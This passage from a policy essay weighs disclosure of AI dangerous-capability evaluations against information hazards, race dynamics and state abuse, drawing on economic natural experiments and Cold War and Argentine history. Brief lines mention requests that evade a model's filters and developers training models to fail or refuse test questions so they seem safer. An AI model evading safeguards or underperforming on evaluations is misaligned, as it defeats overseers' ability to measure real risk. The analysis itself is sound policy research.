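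Kokotajlo now thinks that rivals will race about as hard as they can regardless. This may be true of their effort, but it is less convincing for their funding, because a company may be able to raise more money by showing investors a competitor's impressive result.

Another commenter replies that we should judge a rule that binds every company, not one company's choice to disclose. Such a rule would probably shorten the leader's lead. That would be a loss for safety only if the leader would have spent the extra time on safety, and it might have spent it making money instead. Even then, the loss would count against the rule only if it outweighed the benefit of involving people outside the industry. No one seems to have good evidence on either point.

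Another commenter suggests that companies that spend more on safety may also protect their secrets better. If so, a duty to disclose would hurt careful companies more than reckless ones, whose secrets leak anyway.

Disclosure could also slow a race. Governments or companies that want to agree to stop at a certain capability level need to know whether the others have reached it. Kokotajlo believes a serious slowdown would require international coordination, and secret results would make that harder.

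The race objection seems strongest when a result would reveal a capability that rivals believed was years away. It is weak once a model is on sale, because rivals can test it themselves. It also applies mainly to the less detailed levels of disclosure. If a company announces that its unreleased model can do the work of its best researchers, that alone gives rivals enough reason to hurry, and publishing the test logs would add little.

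### Reasons to restrict

Specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, can create a kind of information hazard that Bostrom calls a data hazard. In an evaluation, such details are mostly in the tasks and transcripts. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, gives as examples detailed information on how to acquire weapons, on critical steps of an attack and on little-known pathogen properties.

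Descriptions of evaluation methods can also be hazardous. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats some research on capability testing as a mutual interest, but warns that methods for drawing out more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share. Charnock and colleagues raise a similar concern about safeguards, because an evaluator who tests them closely learns how to get round them. In the invented network test, publishing that the customers' version solved 2 of 40 networks would be fairly safe, but publishing the requests that got past its filters would be much less safe.

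Redaction can deal with part of this problem. McCaslin and colleagues give a sample biology question in which the pathogen and the laboratory steps are blacked out. Readers can still see the kind of task and a note placing it in the 54th percentile for difficulty. If redaction would leave too little, the developer should give the missing details to an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute, and publish that party's statement about them. The public then knows that someone outside the company has seen the evidence, but must still trust that party's judgement.

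Information hazards don't explain everything that companies leave out. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* considers them unlikely to be the only reason biological tests are opaque. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found that reports were weak on examples of test material and on lists of testing conditions. There are plausible security reasons for some of those gaps, but the one described in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* is harder to excuse. OpenAI did not explain why it thought its o3 model lacked dangerous capabilities even though the model matched or beat human experts on several biological tests. The company could have explained its reasoning without revealing any test questions.

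Publicity can attract misuse even if all the facts are already public. An attacker has many possible methods to consider, and Bostrom notes that public discussion of the most potent ones shortens the search. He calls this an attention hazard. A headline finding that a model is unusually good at a particular kind of attack could create one. However, clumsy suppression can also convince an adversary that an idea is valuable. Developers already name broad dangers such as cyberattacks in their published safety policies, so attackers learn little from a headline that only repeats the category.

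Defenders often need the same results that could help attackers. A hospital may be able to install a software fix within days, but a new vaccine takes far longer. Early publication therefore seems easier to justify for a cyber result than for a biological one, where it may be better to first tell the people who can prepare a defence.

Publishing a test can also make it useless. AI models learn from internet text, so if the questions and answers appear there, a later model might score well from memory and seem more dangerous than it is. A developer could also train a model to fail or refuse those questions, which would make it seem safer. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* suggests sharing tests privately with other developers, governments and evaluators, and publishing a small sample with transcripts. Part of the sample would be random, so that the developer couldn't pick only the tasks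 that made the test look most rigorous. Keeping tests valid is a good reason to withhold most of the tasks, but it isn't a reason to withhold the scores.

Firms and states have legitimate secrets. A method section might reveal a prompting or training technique that a competitor could copy, and Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator who works for several companies could accidentally pass know-how from one to another. They think companies can probably manage these risks with measures that other industries use, including confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts, on-site reading rooms and records of who opened which file. A government has a stronger claim to secrecy when a test finds weaknesses in its own networks, though that claim should end once the weaknesses are fixed.

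People may also speak less frankly if they expect their words to be published. Bostrom cites a study of the US central bank which found that members voiced less dissent once the bank published detailed transcripts of their meetings. This is a reason not to publish everything a safety team says about a model. A developer can still report that its staff disagreed without naming them.

| Reason for restricting | Test took place | Headline finding | Scores | Method | Tasks and transcripts |
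|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct help to attackers | no | rarely | rarely | sometimes | yes |
| Attention from attackers | rarely | sometimes | sometimes | sometimes | yes |
| Validity of the test | no | no | no | sometimes | yes |
| Secrets of firms and states | rarely | sometimes | sometimes | yes | yes |
| Risk of a race | sometimes | yes | yes | sometimes | adds little |

For a model already on sale, few of these reasons justify withholding test scores, and hardly any justify hiding the fact that a test took place. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledges in its proposal *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025) that publishing further detail helps other researchers replicate a test.

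People who hold secrets have an interest in exaggerating these hazards. Bostrom warns that policies restricting information have often served special interests. He quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who thought that many insiders owed their power mainly to their access to classified information. Asawa and Gonzalez see a similar conflict at AI companies, which may sincerely believe that their models are dangerous and still benefit from rules that limit competition. A company that withholds a result should therefore have to say which reason applies and to which level of detail, and an outsider should be able to check the claim.

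### When the body that can act might abuse the result

Suppose a developer finds that an unreleased model can break into most of the networks a country depends on. Only the national government can order urgent repairs everywhere and force the developer to stop using the model. But the government could also take the model and use it against its domestic opponents.

Kokotajlo expects company leaders to tell the White House in such a case, partly to protect themselves. If the president first hears about a secret project from a whistleblower, he may shut it down, but if he already knows and has approved it, he may regard the whistleblower as a traitor. He would also have reason to keep outside experts away, since each might leak. Telling only the president would therefore add very few people to the group in control and might make that group harder to challenge.

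Commenters on the essay disagree about the alternatives. One thinks that honest disclosure to the president would give him overwhelming power, and that if the developers tried to set up a democratic process instead, the government would take it over. Another would prefer that the developers withhold the last steps from the executive branch and make some of the final decisions themselves. But this would leave those decisions to unelected company executives, and in the network example the government might not order repairs in time.

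For networks, the developer may be able to avoid part of the dilemma by reporting each flaw to the firm that maintains the software. The firm can repair the flaw without access to the model or its evaluation scores. This wouldn't work for a danger that only a government can address, or if there were too many flaws to fix quietly.

If the government has to know about a result, the developer could tell others at the same time. An independent evaluator could confirm the result, and legislators from more than one party could receive the scores. A rule made in advance could set a date for publishing the main finding, so that the government couldn't postpone it indefinitely. These measures would make it harder for officials to deny that the model exists, and a whistleblower could point to a result that others had confirmed. They would also increase the risk that attackers learn about the result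 before the repairs are finished.

This kind of outside knowledge has some precedent. Asawa and Gonzalez note that even when nuclear weapons programmes were classified, independent scientists understood the science well enough to warn the public and oppose government policy. But they didn't control the weapons, and their objections mattered only as far as officials had to listen. If a government can ignore its courts and legislature, telling more people about the model won't stop the government from using it. The developer would then have to choose between leaving the country open to attack and giving an unchecked government a powerful weapon.

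## Natural experiments with opened and early-released data

Governments and companies have changed who sees economic statistics, satellite images and pollution readings, sometimes overnight. These changes provide some evidence from outside AI of what happens when more people gain access to a measurement, or when a privileged few lose it, which formal models and scenarios can't show.

Economists call a change a natural experiment when it gives some people, places or periods access to something that others lack, for reasons unrelated to the outcome they want to study. For example, a rule might change on a fixed date, or a satellite's tape recorder might break. Researchers can then compare the two groups much as they would compare patients who got a drug with patients who didn't, although nobody assigned the groups at random.

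A before-and-after comparison can mislead because other things change at the same time, so several of the studies below use a method called difference in differences. Suppose a new rule ends early access to one statistic in July, and suspicious trading before its release falls by 10 units. If suspicious trading before the release of a similar statistic that never had early readers falls by 3 units, the researcher credits the rule with the remaining 7. This is right only if trading before both releases would have changed by the same amount without the rule, which nobody can check directly.

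### A day's notice for British officials

Until July 2017, British ministers, their advisers and other officials received many economic statistics 24 hours before the public did, so that ministers could be ready to comment. Under the official code of practice, the number of early readers should have been strictly limited, but it grew. *Drift Begone! Release Policies and Preannouncement Informed Trading* (Kurov, Sancetta and Wolfe, 2022) reports that the number of people who saw gross domestic product (GDP) figures before release rose from 10 or 11 in the years up to 2009 to around 50 by 2015. More than 100 people had early access to some of the data.

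The Office for National Statistics ended the practice on 1 July 2017, and the Bank of England followed three weeks later. This allowed Kurov and colleagues to compare the same statistics with and without early readers. They checked the pound-dollar exchange rate from 2012 to 2019 for signs of leaks. When retail sales beat the forecasts, for example, the pound usually rises. If it starts to rise half an hour before the figure is public, some traders may already know it.

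Six of the ten statistics they studied moved the pound noticeably. Officials had early access to four of these: retail sales, consumer prices, industrial production and GDP. Officials did not have early access to the other two, which were private surveys of purchasing managers. Before July 2017, the pound began drifting in the direction implied by the retail, price and production figures ahead of their release, and this drift made up 42% of the total movement on average. When retail sales were one standard deviation above the forecast, the pound rose by about 0.22%, including about 0.10 percentage points before the release. The researchers found no such drift before the two private surveys.

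After officials lost their access, the drift shrank by about 94% and the reaction at the moment of release grew by 32%. Reactions to the two surveys and to American statistics weakened over the same period, so the pound had not become more sensitive to news in general. The researchers also found no sign that the 2016 Brexit referendum explained the change.

This is good evidence, but not proof, that early access led to trading on the figures. Kurov and colleagues cannot identify a leaker. Skilled forecasters and firms with private data can also trade ahead of a release, although it is hard to see why they would have stopped in July 2017. There was no significant drift before GDP releases, even though about fifty people saw the figures early, so early access does not always produce a detectable leak.

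The comparison group also consists of only two surveys, and until April 2014 selected traders received the purchasing managers' figures slightly early too, which the researchers had to correct for. The timing of the policy change was not random either. Sancetta's earlier work on leaks led to the change, according to *Documenting information leakages*, Techne's summary of his research. If early readers knew they were suspected, they may have become more careful, and some of the improvement might be due to publicity instead of the rule.

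The new policy kept two narrow forms of early access. One lets an official see a figure early if they need it "to act or make a decision in the public interest". A few people at the Bank of England have received inflation figures this way shortly before a decision on interest rates. This rule ties early access to the power to act on the result. Most of the people who had early access before the change probably did not need to act within a day.

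Selected journalists can also read some figures early in a locked room, but the information must stay there until the release. Researchers use confidential records in secure data centres in much the same way. These rooms need careful policing. At the United States Department of Labor, one person used a phone that should have been in a container, and news organisations installed their own equipment, which the staff could not inspect. The department abolished its locked rooms in 2020.

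### Two seconds for paying customers

The University of Michigan surveys American households about the economy and turns their answers into an index of consumer sentiment. From 2007, the news company Thomson Reuters had the exclusive right to distribute the index, for which it paid more than $1 million. It sent the number to most clients at 9:55:00 a.m., but about a dozen high-speed trading firms paid over $6,000 a month to get it two seconds earlier. Thomson Reuters suspended the arrangement in July 2013 under pressure from the New York Attorney General.

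*Early peek advantage?* (Hu, Pan and Wang, 2017) studied 54 releases with the two-second lead and 34 without it, using trades in futures contracts on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Traders exchanged 2,855 of these contracts in the first second of early access, compared with 87 in a normal second. Bad news lowered the price by about 0.10% in that first second and good news raised it by about 0.07%, mostly within 200 milliseconds. By 9:55:00, the price had fully adjusted and the public number no longer moved it.

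To see whether early access caused this speed, Hu and colleagues compared the sentiment index with two business surveys that everyone received at the same time. After those surveys came out, the price kept drifting for several more seconds. Once Thomson Reuters ended the early release, the price began to drift the same way after the sentiment index came out. Early access therefore seems to have made the market absorb the news faster, and prices settled sooner.

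The main weakness of this comparison is that trading around the two business surveys also fell sharply after July 2013, although nobody had changed how they were released. Hu and colleagues suspect that the suspension discouraged high-speed trading on news in general. If so, it also affected the comparison group, and the difference between the groups does not isolate the effect of early access.

### Whether early access hurt anyone

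Hu and colleagues think ordinary investors lost little. Those investors couldn't profit from the news, but the price was already correct by the time they saw it. Only someone who traded during the two seconds could lose to a firm with early access, and investors who knew about the arrangement could avoid trading then. But Hu and colleagues also report that, while high-speed traders knew about the arrangement, it became more widely known only through front-page articles in June 2013. Investors who hadn't heard of it had no reason to avoid those two seconds.

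Wu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Tiered Information Disclosure*, studied the same two seconds in the prices of individual company shares and reached a less reassuring conclusion. Traders who accepted prices others had posted made substantial profits, which Wu and colleagues think is consistent with higher costs for everyone else. Someone who has offered to sell a share at $50 loses money if a better-informed buyer accepts just before the price rises, and people who expect this will offer worse prices. Over two seconds, one trader's profit is roughly another's loss, so the main question is whether the losers were other high-speed firms or ordinary investors.

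Kurov and colleagues, in the British study, and Hu and colleagues both found that prices adjusted a few seconds more slowly after early access ended. Hu and colleagues consider this a drawback, but Kurov and colleagues see a possible benefit, since ordinary traders may be more willing to trade on a new figure if they don't suspect that others have known it for hours.

The length of the head start probably explains much of the disagreement. An investor can easily stop trading for two seconds at a known time, but avoiding trades in pounds whenever someone might have seen tomorrow's inflation figure is much less practical. Hu and colleagues also point out that faster price adjustment doesn't necessarily make people better off, so their results don't show that selling early access was good overall.

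### Satellite images and gold

Landsat is an American satellite programme that began photographing the Earth's land in 1972. Anyone could buy the images, which at first cost between about $10 and $50. NASA had designed the programme with farming in mind, but geologists gradually learned to use the images to find large faults in the Earth's crust, where gold often occurs.

*The Private Impact of Public Data* (Nagaraj, 2022) uses gaps in this coverage as a natural experiment. The satellites were meant to photograph all land, but clouds hid some regions and the on-board tape recorders often failed, so some places got usable images years later than others. An earlier version, *The Private Impact of Public Maps* (Nagaraj, 2015), divides the land into 9,493 blocks, each the size of one image, and matches them with 740 significant gold discoveries between 1950 and 1990. It compares discoveries in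 blocks that already had images with those in blocks that did not yet have them.

After a region had been mapped, the rate of significant discoveries nearly doubled. The share made by new entrants, known in the gold industry as "juniors", rose from about 10% to 25%. Juniors are small firms with little or no revenue that raise money from investors to explore. According to the earlier version, discoveries by juniors rose by a factor of 5.8 and those by established firms by a factor of 1.7, so established firms made more discoveries than before even though their share fell.

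Nagaraj argues that the shares changed because public data reduced uncertainty. Suppose a deposit is worth 100, and exploring a site costs a large firm 8 and a small firm 15, because the large firm already has crews and aerial photographs. Without a public map, every site has a 10% chance of containing gold and is worth 10 on average, so the large firm explores and the small firm stays away. Then a public map shows that one site in five has a 30% chance and the rest have only 5%. The good sites are worth 30 on average, so both firms explore them, and neither wastes money on the others. The large firm gains too, but the small firm can now enter a business that had been too risky for it.

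The direction of the effect is better established than its size. Comparing each block only with others on the same continent cuts the estimated effect by more than half, though it doesn't disappear. An estimate based on how cloudy a region usually is comes out about seven times as large as the main one. Nagaraj also can't show directly that small firms used the images, because the records of their use no longer exist.

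The earlier version also finds that images had almost three times as large an effect where property rights, regulations and other institutions supported mining. Where institutions were poor, established firms made more discoveries after mapping but juniors did not. This result is less certain than the others because the ratings of institutions come from a 2014 survey, taken decades after the first images, that only 485 of about 4,200 managers answered. But a small firm with a good map plausibly still needs a secure claim to the land before anyone will lend it money.

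Scientists also benefited from Landsat data. *Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science* (Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan, 2020) found that easier access greatly increased the quantity and quality of research.

### Pollution readings in China

The satellite images came from an agency with no stake in where the gold was, but Chinese air-pollution data came from local officials who were also responsible for reducing pollution, so they had an obvious reason to report low numbers.

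In the early 2010s, China began to replace local officials' pollution reports with automatic monitors that sent readings straight to the central government. In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) made 654 comparisons of reported pollution just before and just after a city's monitoring became automatic. Reported levels of PM10, small particles that people can inhale, rose by 35% immediately and stayed higher, so the old reports had been about 26% below what the new monitors recorded.

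Real pollution is unlikely to have jumped in so many places on exactly the days when the monitors changed. But a new instrument can give higher readings for technical reasons even if the old operator was honest, so it would be wrong to attribute the whole 35% to cheating. Greenstone and colleagues also found that people searched online more often for face masks and air filters after automation, which suggests the earlier figures had left some people less protected than they wanted to be.

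*From Fog to Smog* (Barwick, Li and colleagues, 2024) studied how people responded once they could see pollution levels in real time. China introduced public readings in different cities at different dates in 2013 and 2014, so the researchers could compare cities with and without the programme. When pollution was high, people with access to the readings changed their online searches and shopping. Pollution also began to affect housing demand, and a given amount of pollution caused fewer deaths than before. The researchers estimated that the programme's benefits were roughly ten times its costs or more.

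The comparison depends on how similar the early and late cities were. China was also running a wider campaign against pollution in those years, with new rules and a lot of news coverage. If the cities that got readings first also got more of the rules and coverage, the campaign may have caused some of the changes in behaviour.

### Applying the results to AI evaluations

The British and American cases suggest that people with early access to valuable information are likely to use it or pass it to someone who will. In AI, someone who knows before the market that a new model is exceptionally good at breaking into networks could trade shares in its developer or in security companies. A government that reviews models before release should probably keep a list of who sees the results early and restrict their trading, and it should expect the list to grow, as it did in Britain.

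The length of a head start matters even more for AI. If Kokotajlo's guess is right, companies keep frontier capabilities to themselves for months. An investor can stop trading for two seconds, but a hospital can't disconnect its network for six months in case a developer has a model that could attack it. The argument that early access harmed few people because outsiders could stay away therefore doesn't apply to dangerous capabilities.

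Landsat is some evidence that published results would help people outside the leading companies. A small security firm that can't afford to test every frontier model might use published scores to decide which attacks to prepare for, much as juniors used public images to choose where to explore. But the juniors also needed geologists and secure claims to land. Similarly, outsiders who want to influence a decision about AI need experts to interpret the scores and a legal way to object. Without these, more detailed results might mainly help rival companies that already employ such experts, just as only established firms benefited from the images in countries with poor institutions.

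In China, the same reform both informed the public and strengthened the central government. Residents benefited because they could buy masks and air filters, but they gained no formal power to close a factory or dismiss an official. The central government already had the right to overrule local officials, and accurate readings made that right easier to use. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, real authority moved from the local officials, who had produced the numbers, to the central government, which now had them independently. A national government that installed its own tests inside AI companies might likewise get more honest results while concentrating more control in itself.

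These studies measured profits, discoveries, the accuracy of reports and how people protected themselves, but not political control. The data were also fairly safe to publish, since an attacker can do little with an inflation figure or a pollution reading. The benefits the researchers found are therefore relevant mostly to headline findings and scores, and provide very little evidence about whether to publish the logs of a hacking test.

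Pollution is also much easier to define than a dangerous capability. An automatic monitor can replace a dishonest official because people broadly agree on what PM10 is, but automating an AI test would not correct a flaw in the test's design, such as a badly chosen time limit.

A natural experiment with AI evaluation results would be more informative but hard to find. One possible source is unequal access to data from public leaderboards, which rank AI models, though this concerns competition between companies more than control over release. The effect of a new disclosure law would be difficult to separate from everything else that changes in the industry in the same year, because there is no comparable group of frontier developers that the laws don't cover. Researchers could check whether developers delay more releases, or outsiders challenge more of them, after New York's law takes effect.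 But the few developers it covers also release their models in California, which already imposes similar duties, and they mostly sell the same models everywhere.

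## Historical cases of state control over measurements

When a government controls a measurement that decides a political question, there is usually no comparison group, so researchers have to rely on archives and histories. In three of the four cases below, officials controlled a number that the public cared about. In the fourth, two rival governments each kept their measurements secret and used them to limit weapons.

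| | Missile gap, 1957–1961 | Nuclear fallout, 1950s | Argentine inflation, 2007–2015 | Arms agreements, from 1972 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who held the measurement | intelligence agencies and the White House | the agency that tested the bombs | the national statistics office | the US and Soviet governments, separately |
| Who was shut out | Congress, outside analysts, the public | the public and most scientists | everyone who relied on the official index | the public |
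| Decision at stake | how many missiles and bombers to build | whether to keep testing in the air | pay, court awards, help for the poor | whether to accept limits on missiles |
| Reason given | protecting sources | protecting bomb designs | private figures misled people | protecting the satellites |
| What ended the control | better measurements, then a leak | outsiders made their own measurements | a new government | partly ended by a presidential statement |

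### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental missile, which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. In October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Many Americans came to believe that the Soviet Union would soon have far more of these missiles than the United States. Bird and Bird write in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection of histories and declassified documents, that the United States was in fact ahead by 1961 and probably as early as 1959.

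The secret official estimates were wrong too. According to a 1968 talking paper in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), the agencies thought soon after Sputnik that the Soviet Union could have 500 missiles ready by mid-1960 or mid-1961. Fred Kaplan, whose account Bird and Bird reprint, traces the number to an earlier forecast of 500 Soviet bombers. When the bombers did not appear, Air Force analysts essentially applied the same number to missiles. By February 1960 the agencies had lowered their forecast, but it was still far too high.

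| Date | Soviet launchers forecast in February 1960 | Actual launchers |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 35 | 4 |
| Mid-1961 | 140–200 | 4 |
| Mid-1962 | 250–350 | 38 |
| Mid-1963 | 350–450 | 91 |

Some of the best evidence came from the U-2, a spy plane that had been photographing Soviet territory since 1956. Kaplan writes that few officials outside the intelligence agencies, and nobody in Congress, knew about it. In August 1958 Senator Stuart Symington, who hoped to run for president, visited CIA director Allen Dulles with Thomas Lanphier, an executive at the company that made the American Atlas missile. Lanphier had heard that the CIA was missing many Soviet missile tests. Dulles had the claim checked, and the agency's count remained at six. Lanphier's sources had probably counted tests of shorter-range missiles as well.

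Symington wasn't persuaded. He wrote in *Letter From Senator Symington to Eisenhower* that Dulles seemed to have "heavily underrated" Soviet missile development. Eisenhower told him that Symington's sources couldn't know everything that senior officials knew, but did not mention the U-2 or the radar in Turkey that tracked Soviet tests. The president had good reasons to doubt the missile gap but couldn't share them with one of his main critics.

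Dulles had the same difficulty at a Senate hearing in January 1960. A year earlier, the defence secretary had said that the Soviet Union could soon have three missiles for every American one. His successor now said there was no gap. When senators asked why the method of estimating had changed, Dulles replied that the CIA had better evidence of Soviet plans. He would not explain how the agency learned about failed tests, and the senators remained sceptical.

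Eisenhower could not have ended the missile gap controversy by publishing the U-2 photographs. The U-2 had photographed the main test centres but not most of the places where missiles might be, and Eisenhower had suspended the flights for sixteen months, partly because the Soviet Union objected to them. Analysts had to prove that undiscovered launch sites did not exist. By April 1960 they had examined about 95 suspected sites and confirmed only the known test range. Some Air Force officers argued that the Soviet Union was hiding missiles in barns and monasteries.

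Even people who could see the evidence disagreed about what it meant. In August 1960 the Army and Navy forecast 200 Soviet missiles by mid-1963, while the CIA forecast 400 and the Air Force 700. Each service had a financial interest in its forecast, because a large Soviet missile force would justify more money for the Air Force and leave less for the Army and Navy.

The agencies could probably have told more people about this disagreement without revealing the U-2. According to Kaplan, the CIA stopped sending its contractors the annual estimate after 1958, so analysts at RAND, a research organisation that advised the Air Force, got their numbers almost entirely from the Air Force. They checked whether their conclusions still held if the Soviet Union attacked with only 150 or 250 missiles, which they considered cautious because they had read forecasts of 500. This was the right kind of check,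 but selective disclosure still misled them, since they didn't know that some agencies expected only 50.

Satellites provided the missing evidence. In August 1960 the first successful flight of Corona, a secret American satellite programme, produced more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined. More photographs followed, and a Soviet colonel, Oleg Penkovsky, told the CIA and the British that the Soviet claim to a large missile force was a bluff. On 21 September 1961 a new estimate put the number of Soviet launchers at 10 to 25. Four days later the columnist Joseph Alsop leaked its main conclusion in *The Washington Post*.

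By then John F. Kennedy, who had supported the claims of a missile gap, had won the 1960 presidential election. In *Of myths and missiles*, Day rejects the common story that Kennedy was kept uninformed until he took office. But even a full briefing before the election could not have given him the right number, because according to the CIA, the forecast of 140 to 200 launchers for mid-1961 had hardly changed by then.

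The CIA says in its paper that its estimates contributed to the crisis but did not cause it. The agency is judging its own work, though it also admits that the estimates were gross exaggerations. It adds that the government did not publish them, but that the government's defenders and critics both used their conclusions in public. Similarly, if a government tested AI models in secret and a frightening claim about one spread, officials could deny it, but people who already distrusted them could not check the denial.

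### Fallout and baby teeth

In the 1950s the Atomic Energy Commission ran the American nuclear weapons programme and studied the fallout from its tests. In 1953 it began Project Sunshine, which tested biological material from around the world for strontium-90, a radioactive product of nuclear explosions. The historian Wellerstein (2012), in *Bethe on SUNSHINE and Fallout (1954)*, considers the project's cheerful name one of the most deliberately misleading in government.

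Strontium-90 is dangerous partly because the body treats it like calcium. The Committee for Nuclear Information's *Baby Tooth Survey*, a booklet for the public, explains that strontium-90 passes from soil into grass, then into cows and their milk, and then into children's bones and teeth.

The Atomic Energy Commission had a real reason to be careful with data on strontium-90 from US nuclear tests. Fission, the splitting of atoms, produces strontium-90, but fusion, the joining of atoms, does not. The amount released by a test could therefore help a rival work out how much of a bomb's energy came from each, which is a clue to its design. The commission's staff considered this danger in a paper before recommending that it release the data for tests up to 1956. They saw no need for a public announcement, because a scientist planned to use the figures in a separate paper.

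The commission released some information but controlled what came out and when. Its own tests were in dispute, yet a 1954 law, quoted in the Department of Energy's *Human Radiation Experiments*, required it to decide which data it could publish "without undue risk".

According to History News Network's *Children's Teeth, Collected Decades Ago, Can Show the Damage of Nuclear Testing* (2021), officials also played down the risks in public while intelligence agencies and congressional committees investigated opponents of testing. Most readers had no way to judge the conflicting claims scientists made about the danger. The physicist Edward Teller wrote that radiation from the tests might even be helpful, while the chemist Linus Pauling claimed that tests up to 1958 would eventually cause serious defects in about a million children.

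In April 1958, scientists and other residents of St. Louis formed the Committee for Nuclear Information. They thought the community should have accurate information about radiation, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *St. Louis Baby Tooth Survey, 1959-1970*. That December they began asking families to donate children's baby teeth, which they could test for strontium-90 without access to the Atomic Energy Commission's files.

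Baby teeth are a slow way to measure fallout, because children usually keep them for at least six years. This limits what the survey could have contributed to the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. UNC School of Public Health's *Cold War cache of 100,000 baby teeth provides unique opportunity* reports that children born in 1963 had 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as children born in 1950, and that the findings reached Kennedy and the Senate and led to the treaty. But children born in 1963 still had their baby teeth when the treaty was signed, so this comparison must have come later. Missouri Encyclopedia mentions a thirty-fold increase since 1951 that was known shortly before the treaty, and this finding is more likely to have influenced it.

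The survey probably helped, but it's hard to say how much. Alvarez and Mangano (2022) write only that it played a role in ratification. PeaceVoice's *Baby teeth collected six decades ago will reveal the damage* points out that Kennedy was already seeking a test ban. He telephoned one of the committee's founders in spring 1962, according to the UNC School of Public Health, and in July 1963 he spoke publicly about children with cancer in their bones. The survey may have helped him win support for the ban.

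The residents of St. Louis could see, check and speak about the danger of fallout, but stopping nuclear tests required the agreement of the president, the Senate and the Soviet Union. Outsiders who test an AI model after its release are in a similar position. An unreleased model is harder for them to study than fallout, because it leaves nothing for them to collect.

### Argentina's inflation figures

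Argentina's official inflation rate was always public, but the government took control of how its statistics office, INDEC, produced it. According to Stabroek News, President Néstor Kirchner replaced the head of the consumer price unit with a political ally in January 2007. In a letter to a United Nations official, the American Statistical Association (2011) wrote that the government forced out several professional staff and that INDEC then began to publish unrealistically low figures.

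In 2011 INDEC reported annual inflation of 9.7%, while Orlando Ferreres' consultancy estimated about 25%, according to Euromoney's *Argentine government cracks down on economic consultancies*. A worker whose pay also rose by 25% could buy no more than before, but the official figure implied that she could buy about 14% more (1.25 / 1.097 ≈ 1.14). The economist Beker showed that the official numbers made wages seem to soar and hid the extent of poverty.

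Outsiders can collect prices more easily than bomb data, so the government targeted the people who published them. In February 2011 Guillermo Moreno, the official in charge of domestic trade, gave more than half a dozen consultancies 48 hours to explain their methods or face fines. GlobalCapital's *ARGENTINA* reports that INDEC itself reviewed the answers. The government eventually fined eight consultancies under a law against misleading commercial information. Ferreres' firm had to pay 500,000 pesos, about $122,000. Those fined also included Graciela Bevacqua, a former INDEC employee, according to Stocker (2011).

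Argentina's demand that people explain how they reached their numbers was abusive because INDEC judged the people who contradicted it, and the government could punish them if it didn't like their answers. Asking for such an explanation is reasonable in itself, and critics of AI evaluations often ask developers for one.

The consultancies got around the fines with the help of opposition members of Congress, who collected the private estimates and published an average, so no firm had to publish a figure under its own name. MercoPress' *Argentina's Congress 'inflation index' for July, 1.62%, doubles the official rate* (2011) reported that this index had risen by more than 23% over twelve months. Publishing only an average also made each firm's methods harder to check.

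MercoPress (2011) described the alternative figures as an important reference in wage negotiations and court rulings. One consultant told Stabroek News that Moreno was demanding the names of judges who used private estimates to calculate child support or back pay. If the consultant was right, Moreno was trying to control who used the figures as well as who published them.

The official manipulation ended after a new government took office in December 2015. The new government declared a statistical emergency in 2016, according to *Alegato Causa N° 5197/2007 Manipulación de datos en el INDEC* (Luciani and Ipohorski Lenkiewicz, 2024), which outlines the case against Moreno. Private estimates had weakened the previous government's control years earlier but hadn't repaired the official index.

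The courts took until 2024 to convict Moreno of abuse of authority and the destruction of public records in 2006 and 2007. He received a suspended three-year prison sentence and a six-year ban from public office. The conviction did not cover the later fines. Cholila Online (2025) reports that an appeal court upheld it by majority in May 2025, leaving only a possible review by the Supreme Court. La Voz's *La Justicia confirmó la condena contra Guillermo Moreno por manipular datos* reports that the appeal judges refused to add a charge of falsifying official documents. Moreno's defence was that the prosecutors had no proof and were using a trial about six months of events to judge INDEC's work under a whole government, according to Buenos Aires Times' *INDEC case Guillermo Moreno sentenced to 3 years imprisonment*.

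### Satellites and arms agreements

Secret measurements can also make restraint possible. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the first agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which limited their nuclear missiles and missile defences. Isegoria's *They would verify the treaty without on-site inspections, using their own assets*, a blog excerpt, explains that each country would check the other's compliance using its own "national technical means", mainly satellites, instead of inspecting the other's bases. Both promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or other technical means.

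CIA director Richard Helms said that year that confidence in intelligence estimates had allowed President Nixon to enter the talks. In a speech quoted by The Space Review, he called photographic satellites the primary means of verification. Neither government had to believe what the other told it, because each could count missile launchers itself. Having satellites of its own also made the Soviet Union less opposed to American ones. Its loud complaints about "space espionage" had faded once it was flying them, according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents.

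The American government kept the existence of its reconnaissance satellites officially secret until 1978, although interested members of the public knew about them. An internal paper from the NRO, the agency that ran the satellites, warned that the Soviet Union's silent acceptance might be a lure to get the United States to speak openly about them, which other countries could then use against it. The paper also mentions people in Washington who wanted to admit that the satellites existed but keep the results secret.

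The Nixon administration considered publicly acknowledging its reconnaissance satellites in 1972, to reassure people that it would catch any Soviet cheating, but Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, rejected the idea. According to History News Network's *Declassifying the "Fact of" Satellite Reconnaissance*, President Carter later acknowledged them because people doubted that the United States could monitor the arms control agreements. The two governments had reached a deal using secret evidence, but Carter also had to convince people who couldn't see it. He told them only that the measurements were taking place, which is the least detailed of the five levels.

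Isegoria's excerpt suggests that by the early 1970s some Americans overestimated what satellites could verify. The secrecy helped the two countries restrain each other, but it also left a few officials in each country in control of the evidence.

An agreement between countries to limit AI capabilities would be harder to verify by satellite. Satellites can spot missile silos because they are large and take a long time to build, but a photograph of a data centre doesn't show what the models inside can do. Governments would probably need access to each other's models, or an evaluator they all trusted.

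### Secrets that left no records

Historical cases can show how something happened. RAND's analysts, for example, received Air Force estimates, didn't know about the lower ones, and based their calculations on what they had. But four cases can't show how often secrecy has this effect. Adding Japan's withheld radiation forecasts, or the halt to US reports on AI models, would not solve the problem, because nobody has a complete list of cases to choose from.

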